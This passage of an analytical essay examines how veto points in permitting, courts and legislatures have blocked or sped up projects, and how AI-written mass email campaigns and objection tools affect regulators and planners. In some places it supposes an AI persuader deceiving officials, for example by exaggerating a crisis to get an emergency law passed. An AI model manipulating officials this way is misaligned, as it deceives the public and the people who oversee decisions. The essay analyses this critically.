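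Vetoes and planning problems were again hard to separate in 2025, when the Trump administration took back $4 billion from California's bullet train project. *California bullet train agency CEO resigns amid travel scandal* (Yu, 2026) reports that the authority had repeatedly missed deadlines for buying trains. The missed deadlines gave the administration grounds to withdraw the money, but it had already canceled a smaller grant in 2019 and might have found other grounds. California sued, then dropped the case in December 2025 and turned to private investors. By June 2026, the authority had a new business plan and was preparing a six-month agreement as a first step toward a partnership with a private company (Devitt, 2026, *California bullet train preps private partner, OKs business plan*).

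In 2025, California's politicians promised the state's high-speed railway $1 billion a year until 2045. The rail authority also wanted laws to speed up court disputes, environmental reviews and negotiations with utility companies along the 171 miles between Merced and Bakersfield, where it plans to run its first trains. But it did not get most of the legislation it said it needed to stay on schedule, according to CalMatters' *California high-speed rail fails to accomplish most of its legislative goals* (2026).

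A better persuader might have won more money from Congress or convinced landowners to sell sooner. It could have corrected the decision to hire builders before there was land to build on only by persuading whoever made that decision.

### Two power lines from Quebec

In January 2018, Massachusetts chose Northern Pass, a 192-mile transmission line through New Hampshire, to import hydroelectric power from Quebec. The utility company Eversource had been pursuing the line since 2010. New Hampshire's governor, Chris Sununu, supported it, but many towns along the route did not. A week after Massachusetts chose it, New Hampshire's Site Evaluation Committee, which has to approve large energy projects, rejected the line by seven votes to none.

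The committee had held about 70 days of hearings. State law required Eversource to show that the line would not "unduly interfere" with the orderly development of the region, and the committee decided that Eversource had not shown this. That was enough to refuse the project, so the committee did not consider the law's other requirements. The state supreme court upheld the refusal in 2019, and Eversource gave up the project. The governor's support had not helped because the decision belonged to the committee.

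Massachusetts still got its power, through another bidder. Within weeks of the refusal, it turned to that bidder's proposal for a 145-mile line through Maine, called New England Clean Energy Connect. The line needed approval from Maine's utility commission, other state agencies and the federal government. By January 2021, it had the main permits, and construction began.

Opponents in Maine went to the voters instead. Their first measure, in 2020, would have ordered the utility commission to reverse its decision. The state's highest court kept it off the ballot because it held that this was not a proper use of the voters' power to make laws. The opponents then proposed a measure that banned such lines from the forest region this one had to cross, including lines already under construction.

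The two sides spent more than $90 million on the campaign, or over $200 per vote cast. Most of this came from the companies behind the line, while owners of competing power plants paid for much of the opposition. In November 2021, 59% of voters chose the ban, even though the line's supporters had spent more. The result doesn't show how many minds the campaign changed, because polls had found most Mainers against the line as early as 2019.

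After Maine voters approved the ban, the state suspended the line's permit and work stopped, but the company sued. In August 2022, Maine's highest court ruled that the ban could not apply to the line if the company had already done substantial construction in good faith, relying on its permit. The company had spent more than $400 million by then, and in April 2023 a jury unanimously found that it met the test. Construction resumed that summer, and the line began commercial deliveries in January 2026.

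Seven committee members blocked Eversource's project in New Hampshire, while about 240,000 voters failed to block another company's project in Maine, in large part because of timing. The committee refused before Eversource had permission to build, whereas Maine's voters acted after the other company had its permits and had put up towers. This fits the pattern suggested by the studies of power plants and contracts, in which veto points obstruct a project before approval and protect it afterward. That protection also rewards companies that start building early, although the requirement of good faith limits this. A company that raced to build only because it expected to lose a vote might not have won.

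Persuading the voters still had some value for the opponents. The line opened about three years late, and its cost rose from roughly $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Massachusetts electricity customers paid for much of the increase. The owners of competing power plants had three more years without a large new rival, which may have been worth the price of the campaign.

### Data centers and their neighbors

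Some of the companies building data centers, the large computing sites that run AI models, have the most capable AI in the world. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) forecasts that the largest American technology companies will invest more than $800 billion in data centers and AI in 2026. But it also found that developers had canceled at least $260 billion of data-center investment by early October after sustained local opposition. About half of the projects that met such opposition in 2026 were canceled.

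Other counts are lower but show the same trend. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, cites the climate company Relae's count of 16 projects stopped by community opposition between July and September, up from seven a year earlier. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts the investment halted in those months at $64 billion, while Heatmap puts it at about $130 billion. For April to June, the research group Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), but that total includes projects that were only delayed. Dollar totals are imprecise because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, and Heatmap thinks its own total is too low for this reason.

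Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had also passed a ban or temporary halt on data centers in general, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, spread across ten states, went against them on November 3, 2026. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where 71% of people in an October poll favored a temporary ban on new construction. Voters there and elsewhere worried about water, electricity, noise and the land the sites take up.

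Some local governments have halted data centers before anyone proposed one there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several examples. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that lasts until 2031, citing its limited water supply. A company that wants to build in either place must now get the moratorium lifted or wait for it to end before it can argue for a particular site, and it had no chance to oppose the rule as an applicant.

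The effect on construction has been much smaller than one would expect from these numbers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data-center construction, checked the projects in areas with local moratoriums one by one. In October 2026, it estimated that only three were likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three account for 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in those areas. (A gigawatt is about what a large nuclear reactor produces.) The firm expected 38 gigawatts of data centers to come online in 2027. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) explain in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that most of the projects in the moratorium areas were already legally protected or would not need the blocked approval until the moratorium had expired.

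Both sets of figures could be right, because they count different things. Heatmap counts projects that developers abandoned, often at an early stage, while SemiAnalysis counts projects it still expects to be built. A developer who gives up in one county can often try another, just as Massachusetts went to Maine after New Hampshire said no, so $260 billion in cancellations may reduce total construction by less than that amount.

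The California railway had no such choice. If each of three counties has an even chance of refusing, and they decide independently, a railway that must cross all three has a one-in-eight chance of approval, while a data center that needs only one has a seven-in-eight chance of finding a site. The data center developer's AI would then be more useful for finding a willing county than for persuading a hostile one.

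This advantage shrinks if counties start to refuse for the same reasons, and a statewide freeze can remove it. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that in August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centers, but governors and state lawmakers hesitated to follow New York's statewide restrictions. Texas, which had already begun auditing the projects waiting to connect to its grid, then froze state environmental permits on September 21. The freeze also affected developers who had planned to avoid the grid by generating their own power. In October, Oregon stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits for data centers until July 2027.

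Barkin and colleagues expected Texas to provide close to 30% of the capacity that the United States adds in 2028, or roughly 18 gigawatts. That is about eight times what all the local moratoriums together seemed likely to delay, though a short freeze would hold up only part of it. The Texas grid operator planned to file its audit on December 10, but the audit would not by itself reopen permitting. Someone trying to stop data centers or get them moving again would therefore gain more by persuading the governor of Texas than hundreds of town councils.

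Power shortages and other constraints delay even more data center projects than moratoriums do, according to *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026). Persuading a utility to favor a data center doesn't help if the utility has no spare electricity to sell. At most, the developer might persuade it to move someone else's project further back in the queue.

Town councils' refusals of projects from the companies with the best AI are weak evidence about AI persuasion unless the companies are known to have used it on the residents and officials involved. The counts of cancellations and moratoriums don't record whether they did. Rather than campaign publicly, many developers have asked officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which kept residents from learning about a project until late. Barkin and colleagues point out that Amazon and Google have begun to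 drop these agreements.

Even if a company had used AI in every town, its failures would not show how many more towns would have refused without the AI. A better test would randomly assign some towns to a long conversation with the company's AI and the others to an ordinary public meeting, then compare their votes. The company would have to risk its permits to run this test.

Developers can also offer more than arguments. Barkin and colleagues examined the positions of 20 major-party candidates for governor before the November elections. Nine wanted a pause on new construction and eleven wanted conditions. Barkin and colleagues were less worried about the conditions, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade, change its cooling system or negotiate an agreement with the community. Some developers now offer credits on household electricity bills. If residents object mainly to paying for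 someone else's data center, these credits may change more votes than a chatbot's arguments would.

### Why American infrastructure stalls

Fukuyama blames delays on the number of people who can say no to a project. In an essay for The American Interest, written around the 2016 election, he argued that the United States duplicates powers instead of dividing them. Several federal agencies may review the same project, and state and city agencies then review it again under their own laws. In his account, Republicans don't want to pay for infrastructure, Democrats are comfortable "permitting new projects to death", and well-organized interest groups take advantage of every opening.

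He thinks the courts make this much worse. Congress and the states gave many people the right to sue over environmental reviews, so agencies try to write reviews that no judge could fault. The review for raising the Bayonne Bridge, between New Jersey and Staten Island, took five years and ran to 10,000 pages. Plans to deepen Oakland's harbor began in the late 1970s, but lawsuits helped delay completion until the mid-1990s. Rotterdam completed a similar project much faster at around the same time.

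California is his extreme case. Anyone can sue under the state's environmental review law without revealing who is behind the lawsuit, and can sue again each time an agency makes another discretionary decision. Only about 5% of these lawsuits overturn a project, but many banks won't lend while one is pending. Established environmental groups file 13% of the lawsuits. Most come from business competitors, trade associations, unions and private individuals, and 11% come from other government agencies. These figures are from a law firm's report written to document abuse of the law, so they may be unfavorable to the people who sue.

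People often reply that reviews and lawsuits also stop bad projects. In Memphis, for example, a citizens' lawsuit that reached the Supreme Court in 1971 helped keep an interstate highway out of Overton Park. Fukuyama writes that nobody would contest the need to assess the environmental effects of large projects, because history is full of badly planned ones that did unexpected harm. He also cites an estimate that only 1% of federal decisions under the national review law end up in court, but argues that the threat of a lawsuit slows down the other 99%.

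The reply is stronger when promoters' numbers are unreliable, as they often are for large projects. A review that stops a railway worth less than it costs has saved the public money, even though the railway's backers will call it a failure of government. Judging whether the American system stops too many projects would require estimating what the blocked ones would have been worth, and promoters' forecasts are a poor basis for that estimate.

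Fukuyama's explanation fits Northern Pass better than it fits the other cases. In California, lawsuits delayed the bonds, but hiring builders too early was the authority's own mistake. In Maine, the courts let a power line proceed after voters had rejected it, so an extra veto point helped the builder. Hundreds of local moratoriums have so far slowed data centers less than one might expect in a vetocracy, because most cover only a small area for a limited time.

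He would like the executive branch to have more authority to coordinate reviews, and he would let fewer people sue at the state level. He describes Germany as a partial model because it gives a single authority about six months to review a project and limits court challenges. He concedes that this doesn't guarantee success, since Berlin's new airport still ran years late. Under such a system, a company that now has to satisfy a dozen agencies and survive several lawsuits would have one office to convince, and its opponents would have fewer chances to correct that office if the company misled it.

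## AI-written campaigns aimed at regulators and planners

The records of blocked railways, power lines and data centers don't show whether anyone used AI to argue for or against the projects. Since 2025, though, reporters have uncovered several campaigns that sent officials large numbers of messages through software sold as AI-powered. In the best-known case, the officials then voted as requested.

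### Twenty thousand emails in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules for gas furnaces and water heaters, which give off nitrogen oxides, an ingredient of smog. The rules set a target for zero-emission models to make up 30% of manufacturers' sales in 2027 and 90% by 2036. According to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, manufacturers would have paid $100 for each gas furnace within the target and $500 for each one beyond it. The fees for water heaters would have been half as much. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

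On June 6, 2025, the district's board rejected the rules 7 to 5. The board had received more than 20,000 comments against them, while an ordinary agenda item attracts a handful. In February 2026, a Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. Klink did not tell the newspaper who had paid for the campaign.

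Klink had already discussed the campaign in a sponsored interview, Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. In it, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. When the district amended the rules partway through, the campaign had to start again. The second round produced three times as many emails as the first, which suggests roughly 5,000 in the first round and 15,000 in the second. Even if every email came from a different person, only about 4% of the people contacted sent one.

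Some of the emails looked strange to the district's staff. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one thanked the executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written, and that several came from a single CiviClick address under different names. The staff contacted 172 of the named senders, and only five replied. Two confirmed their letters, and three knew nothing about them.

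The district correctly said this was too little evidence to draw a conclusion. If the 172 people were typical and none of the others had a complaint, about 350 of the 20,000 emails were sent without the named person's knowledge. If the five who replied were typical, the number was about 12,000.

AI may not have written any of the emails. Clevinger confirmed to Takemura that CiviClick offers AI tools for personalizing messages but denied using them in this campaign. Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club campaigner, told her he was highly skeptical of that denial. In the sponsored interview, Clevinger had boasted of "personalized 1-to-1 messages" instead of form letters. AI makes such messages easy to produce, but older software can also vary a letter by shuffling prepared paragraphs.

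Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, and published a search tool that lets residents check whether a comment was submitted under their name, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*. In March 2026, 22 state and local elected officials made a similar request in a letter described in Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). ("Astroturf" means fake grassroots support.) As of mid-March, no formal investigation had begun.

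### The Bay Area and North Carolina

The March letter also covered a campaign around San Francisco, where a business coalition had used a platform called Speak4 to email the regional air district's board members. A watchdog group obtained 85 of these emails through a public records request, and the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten were sent in the names of people who had not agreed to them. The emails asked for studies of the economic effects of new rules. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) says the law already requires the district to do these studies. If so, the emails had no value as an argument and could work only by making board members think that many residents were worried.

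The energy company Williams was behind an email campaign in North Carolina supporting its plan to add 24 miles of gas pipeline near Winston-Salem. In July 2025, the Forsyth County commissioners began to receive dozens of nearly identical emails a day in favor of the project. One came from an address that began with "sexdemon". When the commissioners wrote back, the few people who answered said they had not sent anything.

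Soraghan (2025), in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*, found that the companies' explanations did not match. Williams said residents sent the messages themselves from a web page. But Williams's representative told the commissioners that people had opted in to supporting energy infrastructure in general, and he would not confirm that each had agreed to this message. Clevinger said CiviClick was only "a conduit" and did not run campaigns, which is hard to reconcile with his account of the "grueling work" it had done in California.

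| | Southern California | Bay Area | Forsyth County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | CiviClick | Speak4 | CiviClick |
| What the emails asked for | Rejection of rules on gas appliances | More studies before new air rules | Support for a gas pipeline |
| Known number of emails | More than 20,000 | 85 | 1,000 to 1,500, by one commissioner's count |
| Named senders who denied involvement | 3 of the 5 who replied to staff | At least 10 | All of the handful who replied |
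| Result | Board rejected the rules, 7–5 | District still considering rules in March 2026 | Unanimous resolution critical of the pipeline |

The commissioners, four Republicans and three Democrats, asked federal regulators to deny the pipeline a permit unless their safety and environmental concerns were resolved. One of them, Dan Besse, had doubted that such a resolution would get even four votes, according to Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired* (2025). The board's Republican chair, Don Martin, said the emails made people doubt whatever else the company told them. The emails were only part of the reason for the vote, and the resolution also cited electricity rates and the risk of putting another pipeline beside three existing ones. The county had no veto, because the permit was up to a federal commission.

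Officials in Forsyth County discovered the problem before they voted, by answering their mail, but in Southern California the public learned of it eight months after the vote. The success of a mass campaign may therefore depend less on how well the letters are written than on whether anyone replies to them before the vote.

### What moved the board

Both sides in Southern California had reasons to say that the emails decided the vote. Klink, who said they "made the ultimate difference", and CiviClick both sell campaigns like this one. Supporters of the rules would rather blame the loss on forgery than on public opinion. The Los Angeles Times reported that the emails "almost certainly" influenced the board, but attributed this to unnamed people inside the agency. Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025) explains the result without mentioning the emails.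 A supporter of the rules who had watched the whole meeting wrote it three days after the vote.

Other pressures on the board could also explain its decision. The gas company and its allies had wrongly called the rules a ban on gas appliances. The top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles warned the board that he would challenge any such ban in court, and a federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's gas ban in 2023. Klink told the Los Angeles Times that the emails were part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Most board members are mayors, council members or county supervisors, and they would probably take a resolution from a neighboring city more seriously than an email.

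Holly Mitchell, a county supervisor who voted for the rules, said in a statement published by Los Angeles County that industry lobbying had also "heavily weakened" them before the board voted.

The members who voted no mostly talked about cost. Patricia Lock Dawson, the mayor of Riverside, said that "poverty is a health issue, too". Six of the seven no votes came from members representing places in Orange, Riverside and San Bernardino counties. Klink's interview suggests that the campaign aimed particularly at Riverside and San Bernardino, where developers are building new homes. The pattern is equally consistent with the emails having worked and with these members having always been the most likely to object. The best evidence that public pressure mattered is a remark by Carlos Rodriguez of Yorba Linda, who said some constituents were ready to run him out of town. He may have learned this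 from the emails, phone calls or conversations in the street.

Clevinger said the campaign had "won by one vote", but if one of the seven had switched, the result would have been a 6–6 tie, which normally defeats a motion. The emails therefore had to change at least two votes to be decisive, unless the board's thirteenth member, who isn't listed on either side, would have voted yes.

Public records could help settle this. They might show how many emails each member received and when, and researchers could compare this with what members had said about the rules earlier. If two members had favored the rules before the second round of emails and opposed them afterward, Klink's claim would look much stronger. The board could also vote again after the district removed every comment it couldn't verify. If the same seven members voted no, the emails probably hadn't mattered much. But the board sent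 the rules back to a committee, and by March 2026 it had set no date to reconsider them.

### Persuading, faking and swamping

A flood of comments can affect a decision by misleading officials about how many people care, or by taking up so much staff time that officials decide late or carelessly. Neither effect requires changing an official's view of the proposal itself, which is the kind of persuasion the chatbot experiments measured.

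The American campaigns relied mostly on the number of messages they sent, and AI helped mainly by making mass-produced messages look individually written. According to Carolina Political Review, CiviClick advertises that its message generator is 86% less likely to produce messages that legislative staff will flag as form emails. A more persuasive model would add little, because an official who counts letters doesn't need to find any of them convincing.

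The number of emails can be misleading even when every sender is real. Klink says that he wanted "real emails from real voters", and if he got them, his campaign resembled the petition experiments, in which AI got people to act on views they already held. But a letter normally shows that someone cared enough to write it, and AI can reduce that effort to zero, as Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, said in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Twenty thousand people who each clicked a button are about 0.1% of the district's population, and their emails are very little evidence of what the rest think.

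Evidence on staff time is weaker. In a hearing transcript from CalMatters, Cabaldon asked colleagues to imagine a town of fewer than 10,000 people that receives 20,000 to 50,000 comments two days before a vote. The town couldn't read them, but he did not say this had happened anywhere. In Southern California, the emails gave the staff extra work, but the board voted anyway.

### Objections for £45

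British planning offers a clearer example of AI that supplies arguments. Hannah and Paul George, a couple from Kent, spent what they estimate were hundreds of hours opposing plans to turn a building near their home into a mosque. They then created Objector, which went on sale in late 2025. It scans a planning application for grounds on which someone could object and ranks them as high, medium or low impact, according to a Guardian report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the NIMBY equilibrium?*. ("Nimby" stands for "not in my back yard".)

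If Objector finds valid grounds for an objection, the user can pay £45 for letters, a speech to the planning committee and a video aimed at councillors. Objector's makers say they limit errors by checking the results of two AI systems against each other, according to Pinsent Masons' *Planning system 'must keep pace' with increased AI use in objections*.

The case for such tools is that developers have always been able to hire planning consultants, while most residents could not. Planning Portal's *Planning news* (2025) reports that some campaigners recommend ordinary ChatGPT for the same reason and compare it to having a planning solicitor at their fingertips. This is a good argument, because the council ought to know if an application breaks a local policy, whether or not the person who noticed could afford a lawyer.

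Planning lawyers worry about the accuracy and volume of AI-written objections. Some have reportedly cited court cases and appeal decisions that don't exist, and an official who relied on one could make a decision that a court would later overturn. Robbie Owen of the law firm Pinsent Masons fears that AI will add to the piles of documents in the six-month examinations of nationally significant infrastructure. Because the time is limited, examiners might give each document less attention rather than delay the decision.

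Duck (2026) writes in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* that planning officers now commonly receive many nearly identical letters, full of legal claims that have little to do with the proposal. He cites Paul Smith, who runs a land development company, as saying that a single scheme can attract thousands of long objections based on similar templates. Smith is describing his own industry's opponents, and his figure is a remark rather than a count. There seems to be no published figure for how many objections Objector has produced, how much they have added to caseloads or how many decisions they have changed.

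Flooding a council with objections through Objector would be expensive, since a thousand toolkits would cost £45,000. It would be cheaper for one neighbor to buy a toolkit and the others to copy the letter or have a free chatbot reword it.

English planning officers are supposed to judge an application by the local plan and other relevant planning matters, not by how many people object. A single letter that identifies a real breach of policy can give them a lawful reason to recommend refusal, and further copies of it add nothing. Finding such breaches is the part of Objector's work that could count as persuasion. But elected councillors decide many of the most disputed applications, and Duck warns that many objections can influence them even when the points are weak. A developer can appeal against a refusal, which offers some protection if the councillors had no good planning reason, but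 the appeal takes time and money.

### Sorting, checking and discounting

Agencies can use AI to analyze consultation responses, including those written with AI's help. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from the British housing ministry (MHCLG), describes PlanAI, a tool that summarizes consultation responses. In its first trial, around Cambridge, PlanAI cut the time needed to analyze responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Five more planning authorities then tried it and saved around 90% of their analysis time.

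These figures cover only one step. Some authorities spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting the data and rerunning the tool until its output was usable. In Greenwich, which had 3,000 comments from 600 people, PlanAI matched some comments to the wrong policies. Officers still had to check its work. In a later Cambridge consultation, about 5% of people asked for a human to read their response. The trials concerned long-term local plans, not disputes over particular buildings, and the ministry does not mention any organized mass commenting.

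Even so, a time saving of this size could remove much of the benefit of swamping an office. If a council receives 2,000 letters and an officer needs ten minutes for each, the work takes 333 hours, or about nine full-time weeks. A 90% saving would reduce it to less than a week, plus the preparation. But sorting doesn't correct a false impression of public feeling. Some of PlanAI's reports did not show how many people had raised each issue until the authorities had this changed. The original version might have been safer for a council facing thousands of copied letters, because it left out the counts that those letters would inflate.

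Identity checks address forged names but make commenting harder for real people. The Southern California district is considering a system that would require all commenters to prove they are human. Planning Magazine also mentions simpler measures, such as asking for a ZIP code, but a campaign with a list of names and addresses could easily supply one. A link that each named sender must click would stop more forgeries. Plummer fears that every additional check will deter some genuine commenters, while the flood of comments makes officials trust all of them less.

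It is unclear how much officials already discount mass comments. The North Carolina commissioners discounted them after they caught the sender, and then held the campaign against the company. In the 2020 experiment, however, state legislators' offices answered AI-written letters almost as often as human-written ones.

California enacted Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, in 2026. It passed the Assembly 74–0 and the Senate 37–0 in August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on September 30. Under its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's laws on open meetings, public records and environmental review. The law also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. People may still use AI for their own comments if they don't send far more than a person ordinarily would.

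The law might not have stopped the campaign that inspired it. If Clevinger is right that CiviClick used no AI, the ban would not have applied, even to emails sent in people's names without their knowledge. The ban also doesn't cover a chatbot that persuades 10,000 real residents to send one letter each. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis written before the bill passed, notes that no agency treated AI as a person anyway, so the effect of declaring that it isn't one was unclear.

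Agencies may use detection tools that another state law requires AI companies to provide. But the committee describes those tools as covering images, audio and video, and most public comments are text. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill partly because officials might have to question people to find out whether they had used AI. Californians can currently comment at local public meetings without giving their real names. An agency might also dismiss an unwelcome comment by calling it AI-written.

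### Help for applicants

Developers use AI too. Duck reports that applicants now use it for planning statements, heritage assessments and financial documents, and that it can save smaller companies the cost of consultants. English councils are due to test a Google tool for processing applications, which the government hopes will help it reach its target of 1.5 million new homes.

For large developers, AI mostly makes planning applications cheaper to prepare. Their consultants already wrote competent applications, so the new ones may be no stronger. Neighbors who used to send a few angry paragraphs can now cite the relevant policies, which narrows the gap in quality. Small builders have more to gain than large developers because they often lacked expert help, as the neighbors did. On a plan for three houses, the improvements on both sides might roughly cancel out.

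Campaigns for and against a project that needs many separate approvals would not cancel out, because getting one refusal is easier than getting every consent. Applicants also can't safely copy the mass campaigns. The pipeline company tried this with the same platform that opponents of the gas rules used, and the vote against it was unanimous. Two cases are too few to show that mass emails work better for blockers, but a builder has more to lose if officials catch it cheating, because it needs them to trust its promises about safety and cost.

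Applicants might gain more by using AI before they file. A developer could run a draft application through a tool like Objector, see which policies the draft seems to break, and change the design. Neighbors would have fewer valid grounds for objection, and the council would get a better application. Faster processing should also help applicants. But neither a better application nor faster processing would do much to ease the political pressure on a councillor who has received a thousand letters and has an election coming up.

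## How vetoes have been suspended, captured or bypassed

Governments can sometimes change veto points that a company or campaign group usually has to accept. Legislators can waive a review, a ruling party can fill a court with its allies, and an agency can replace officials who might refuse an order. If a persuader could bring about such changes, the long odds of winning every clearance would matter much less. Governments have suspended procedures and captured courts before, but none has yet replaced most of its soldiers or officials with AI, so claims about what would happen if one did are forecasts.

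### A gas terminal in ten months

In April 2021, the energy company Uniper canceled its plan for a floating terminal to import liquefied natural gas (LNG) at Wilhelmshaven, on Germany's North Sea coast. Global Energy Monitor's *Wilhelmshaven FSRU* reports that Uniper thought the site might do better as a hydrogen hub. Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Three days later, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced terminals at Wilhelmshaven and Brunsbüttel, and the Wilhelmshaven terminal opened on December 17, according to the online archive German History in Documents and Images.

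That is less than ten months, while an analyst quoted by Clean Energy Wire said a big import terminal usually takes around five years. The government's own account, *Our country is capable of new beginnings at a rapid speed*, gives a figure of under 200 days, which must be counted from some time after Scholz's announcement.

The comparison with five years is a little unfair, because the Wilhelmshaven terminal is mostly a chartered ship moored at a jetty, with 26 kilometers of new pipeline. In March 2025, S&P Global reported that an onshore terminal was not due until 2027, about five years after the decision to hurry. Onshore terminals still needed an environmental review, but they are also much harder to build than a mooring, so these dates don't show how much time the change in the law saved.

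The law itself took less than four weeks. On the evening of Friday, April 29, the economy ministry emailed its draft to other ministries, gave them until the end of Monday to comment, and said it would treat silence as consent (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz, 2023). The governing parties introduced the bill on May 10. The lower house of parliament, the Bundestag, passed it on May 19, and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, agreed the next day.

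The *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung des Einsatzes verflüssigten Erdgases* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2022) removed or shortened many of the steps at which someone could cause delay. It required authorities to skip the environmental review of a floating terminal if faster approval could help prevent or manage a gas crisis. The public got four days to see the draft decision. For some permits, people had one week to inspect the plans and one more to object. Builders could start before their application was complete, and a lawsuit did not automatically stop the work. All disputes went straight to the Federal Administrative Court, with no appeal.

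But Germany had suspended procedures without removing any veto player. Permitting authorities could still refuse a terminal that broke the remaining rules, and a judge could still order a halt. The law also applied only to named sites and the works they needed, and most of its special rules were set to expire on June 30, 2025.

### Whether persuasion could have done the same

Everyone who had to agree could see the danger. According to the Bundestag's printed bill (2022), Russia supplied 40% of Germany's gas. In the lead committee, the three governing parties voted for the bill and the three opposition groups abstained (*Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Klimaschutz und Energie*, 2022). The largest opposition group, the Christian Democrats, complained that the law was too slow and wanted parliament to approve the sites itself. The governing parties included the Greens, who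 might normally have led the defense of environmental reviews.

Some supporters disliked what they were voting for. The Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2022) records the Social Democrat Bengt Bergt saying in the debate that liquefied gas was not climate-friendly and that Germany was importing it out of necessity.

Tsebelis's model explains how people can accept a policy they would have rejected a few months earlier, even though their preferences haven't changed. Suppose a storm in the power-line case destroys 500 megawatts of existing lines and moves the status quo from 0 to -5. The commission still prefers a line of size 1, but the largest line it will accept rises from 2 to 7, which expands the winset more than most persuaders could.

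An AI can't make the status quo worse by talking, but it might convince people that things are worse than they are. Using an invented crisis to get a law like Germany's passed seems close to impossible, because the AI would have to fool several ministries, two chambers of parliament and the state governments, while gas companies could see how much gas was in the pipes.

Exaggerating a real crisis would be easier. The Christian Democrats pointed out that the economy ministry had not backed up its latest figure for Russia's share, but parliament went ahead anyway. Clean Energy Wire's *Speedy LNG terminal opening should set pace for infrastructure modernisation* cites a media report that, by the time the first terminal opened, the ministry estimated Germany might end up with far too much import capacity if it built everything it had planned. This estimate doesn't show that anyone had exaggerated,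 but people who have a weekend to comment on a bill are unlikely to check how many terminals the country needs.

As in Washington lobbying, a crisis would probably favor whoever had prepared for it. But even an AI with hundreds of draft laws ready would have to wait for a crisis that one of them appeared to solve, then act quickly. The wide agreement of spring 2022 lasted little more than a year. In 2023, the Bundestag extended the law to a site at Mukran, on the island of Rügen, by only 369 votes to 300. The Christian Democrats, the Left and the far-right AfD all voted against, according to *Ausbau der LNG-Gas-Infrastruktur*.

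Some governments gain much broader powers in an emergency. On May 24, 2022, Hungary's parliament amended the constitution to let the government declare an emergency because of a war in a neighboring country. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán declared one within hours, which let him override laws by decree, and his government renewed it repeatedly. Germany's gas law, dated the same day, was a response to the same war, but in Hungary hardly anyone was left who could block the government.

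### How Hungary lost its checks

Orbán's Fidesz party and its small ally won the April 2010 election with about 53% of the vote. The electoral system gave them 263 of the 386 seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament, five more than the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution.

That summer, parliament changed how it nominated judges to the Constitutional Court, so that the governing parties no longer needed opposition support. In the fall, the court struck down a retroactive tax on severance pay. Parliament responded by taking away most of the court's power to review tax and budget laws. In 2011, parliament raised the number of judges from 11 to 15 and passed a new constitution with the votes of the governing parties alone.

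The government also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which emptied many senior posts at once. The European Union's top court ruled in November 2012 that this was illegal age discrimination, but by then new judges held many of the posts. The Constitutional Court kept striking down some laws, so in 2013 parliament wrote several of them into the constitution and barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. In 2014, under a new electoral law, Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority with about 45% of the vote.

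Persuasion mattered most at the beginning, when Fidesz had to win an election. Even then, it was helped by a leaked recording of the previous government's prime minister admitting that his party had lied about the economy. Afterward, Orbán didn't need to change the judges' minds, because he could outvote, restrict or replace them. An AI that had moved one or two percent of voters in 2010 might have decided whether he got the two-thirds majority that made the later changes possible. This is the clearest historical support for the fear that a small persuasive advantage in the right place could have enormous effects.

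A leader may not have to convince voters that weakening a court is a good idea. In a 2020 American study, the political scientists Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik found that only a small fraction of voters would abandon their preferred candidate for behaving undemocratically. The others might dislike an attack on the courts but still support their candidate because they dislike the other party more.

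### Where a court said no

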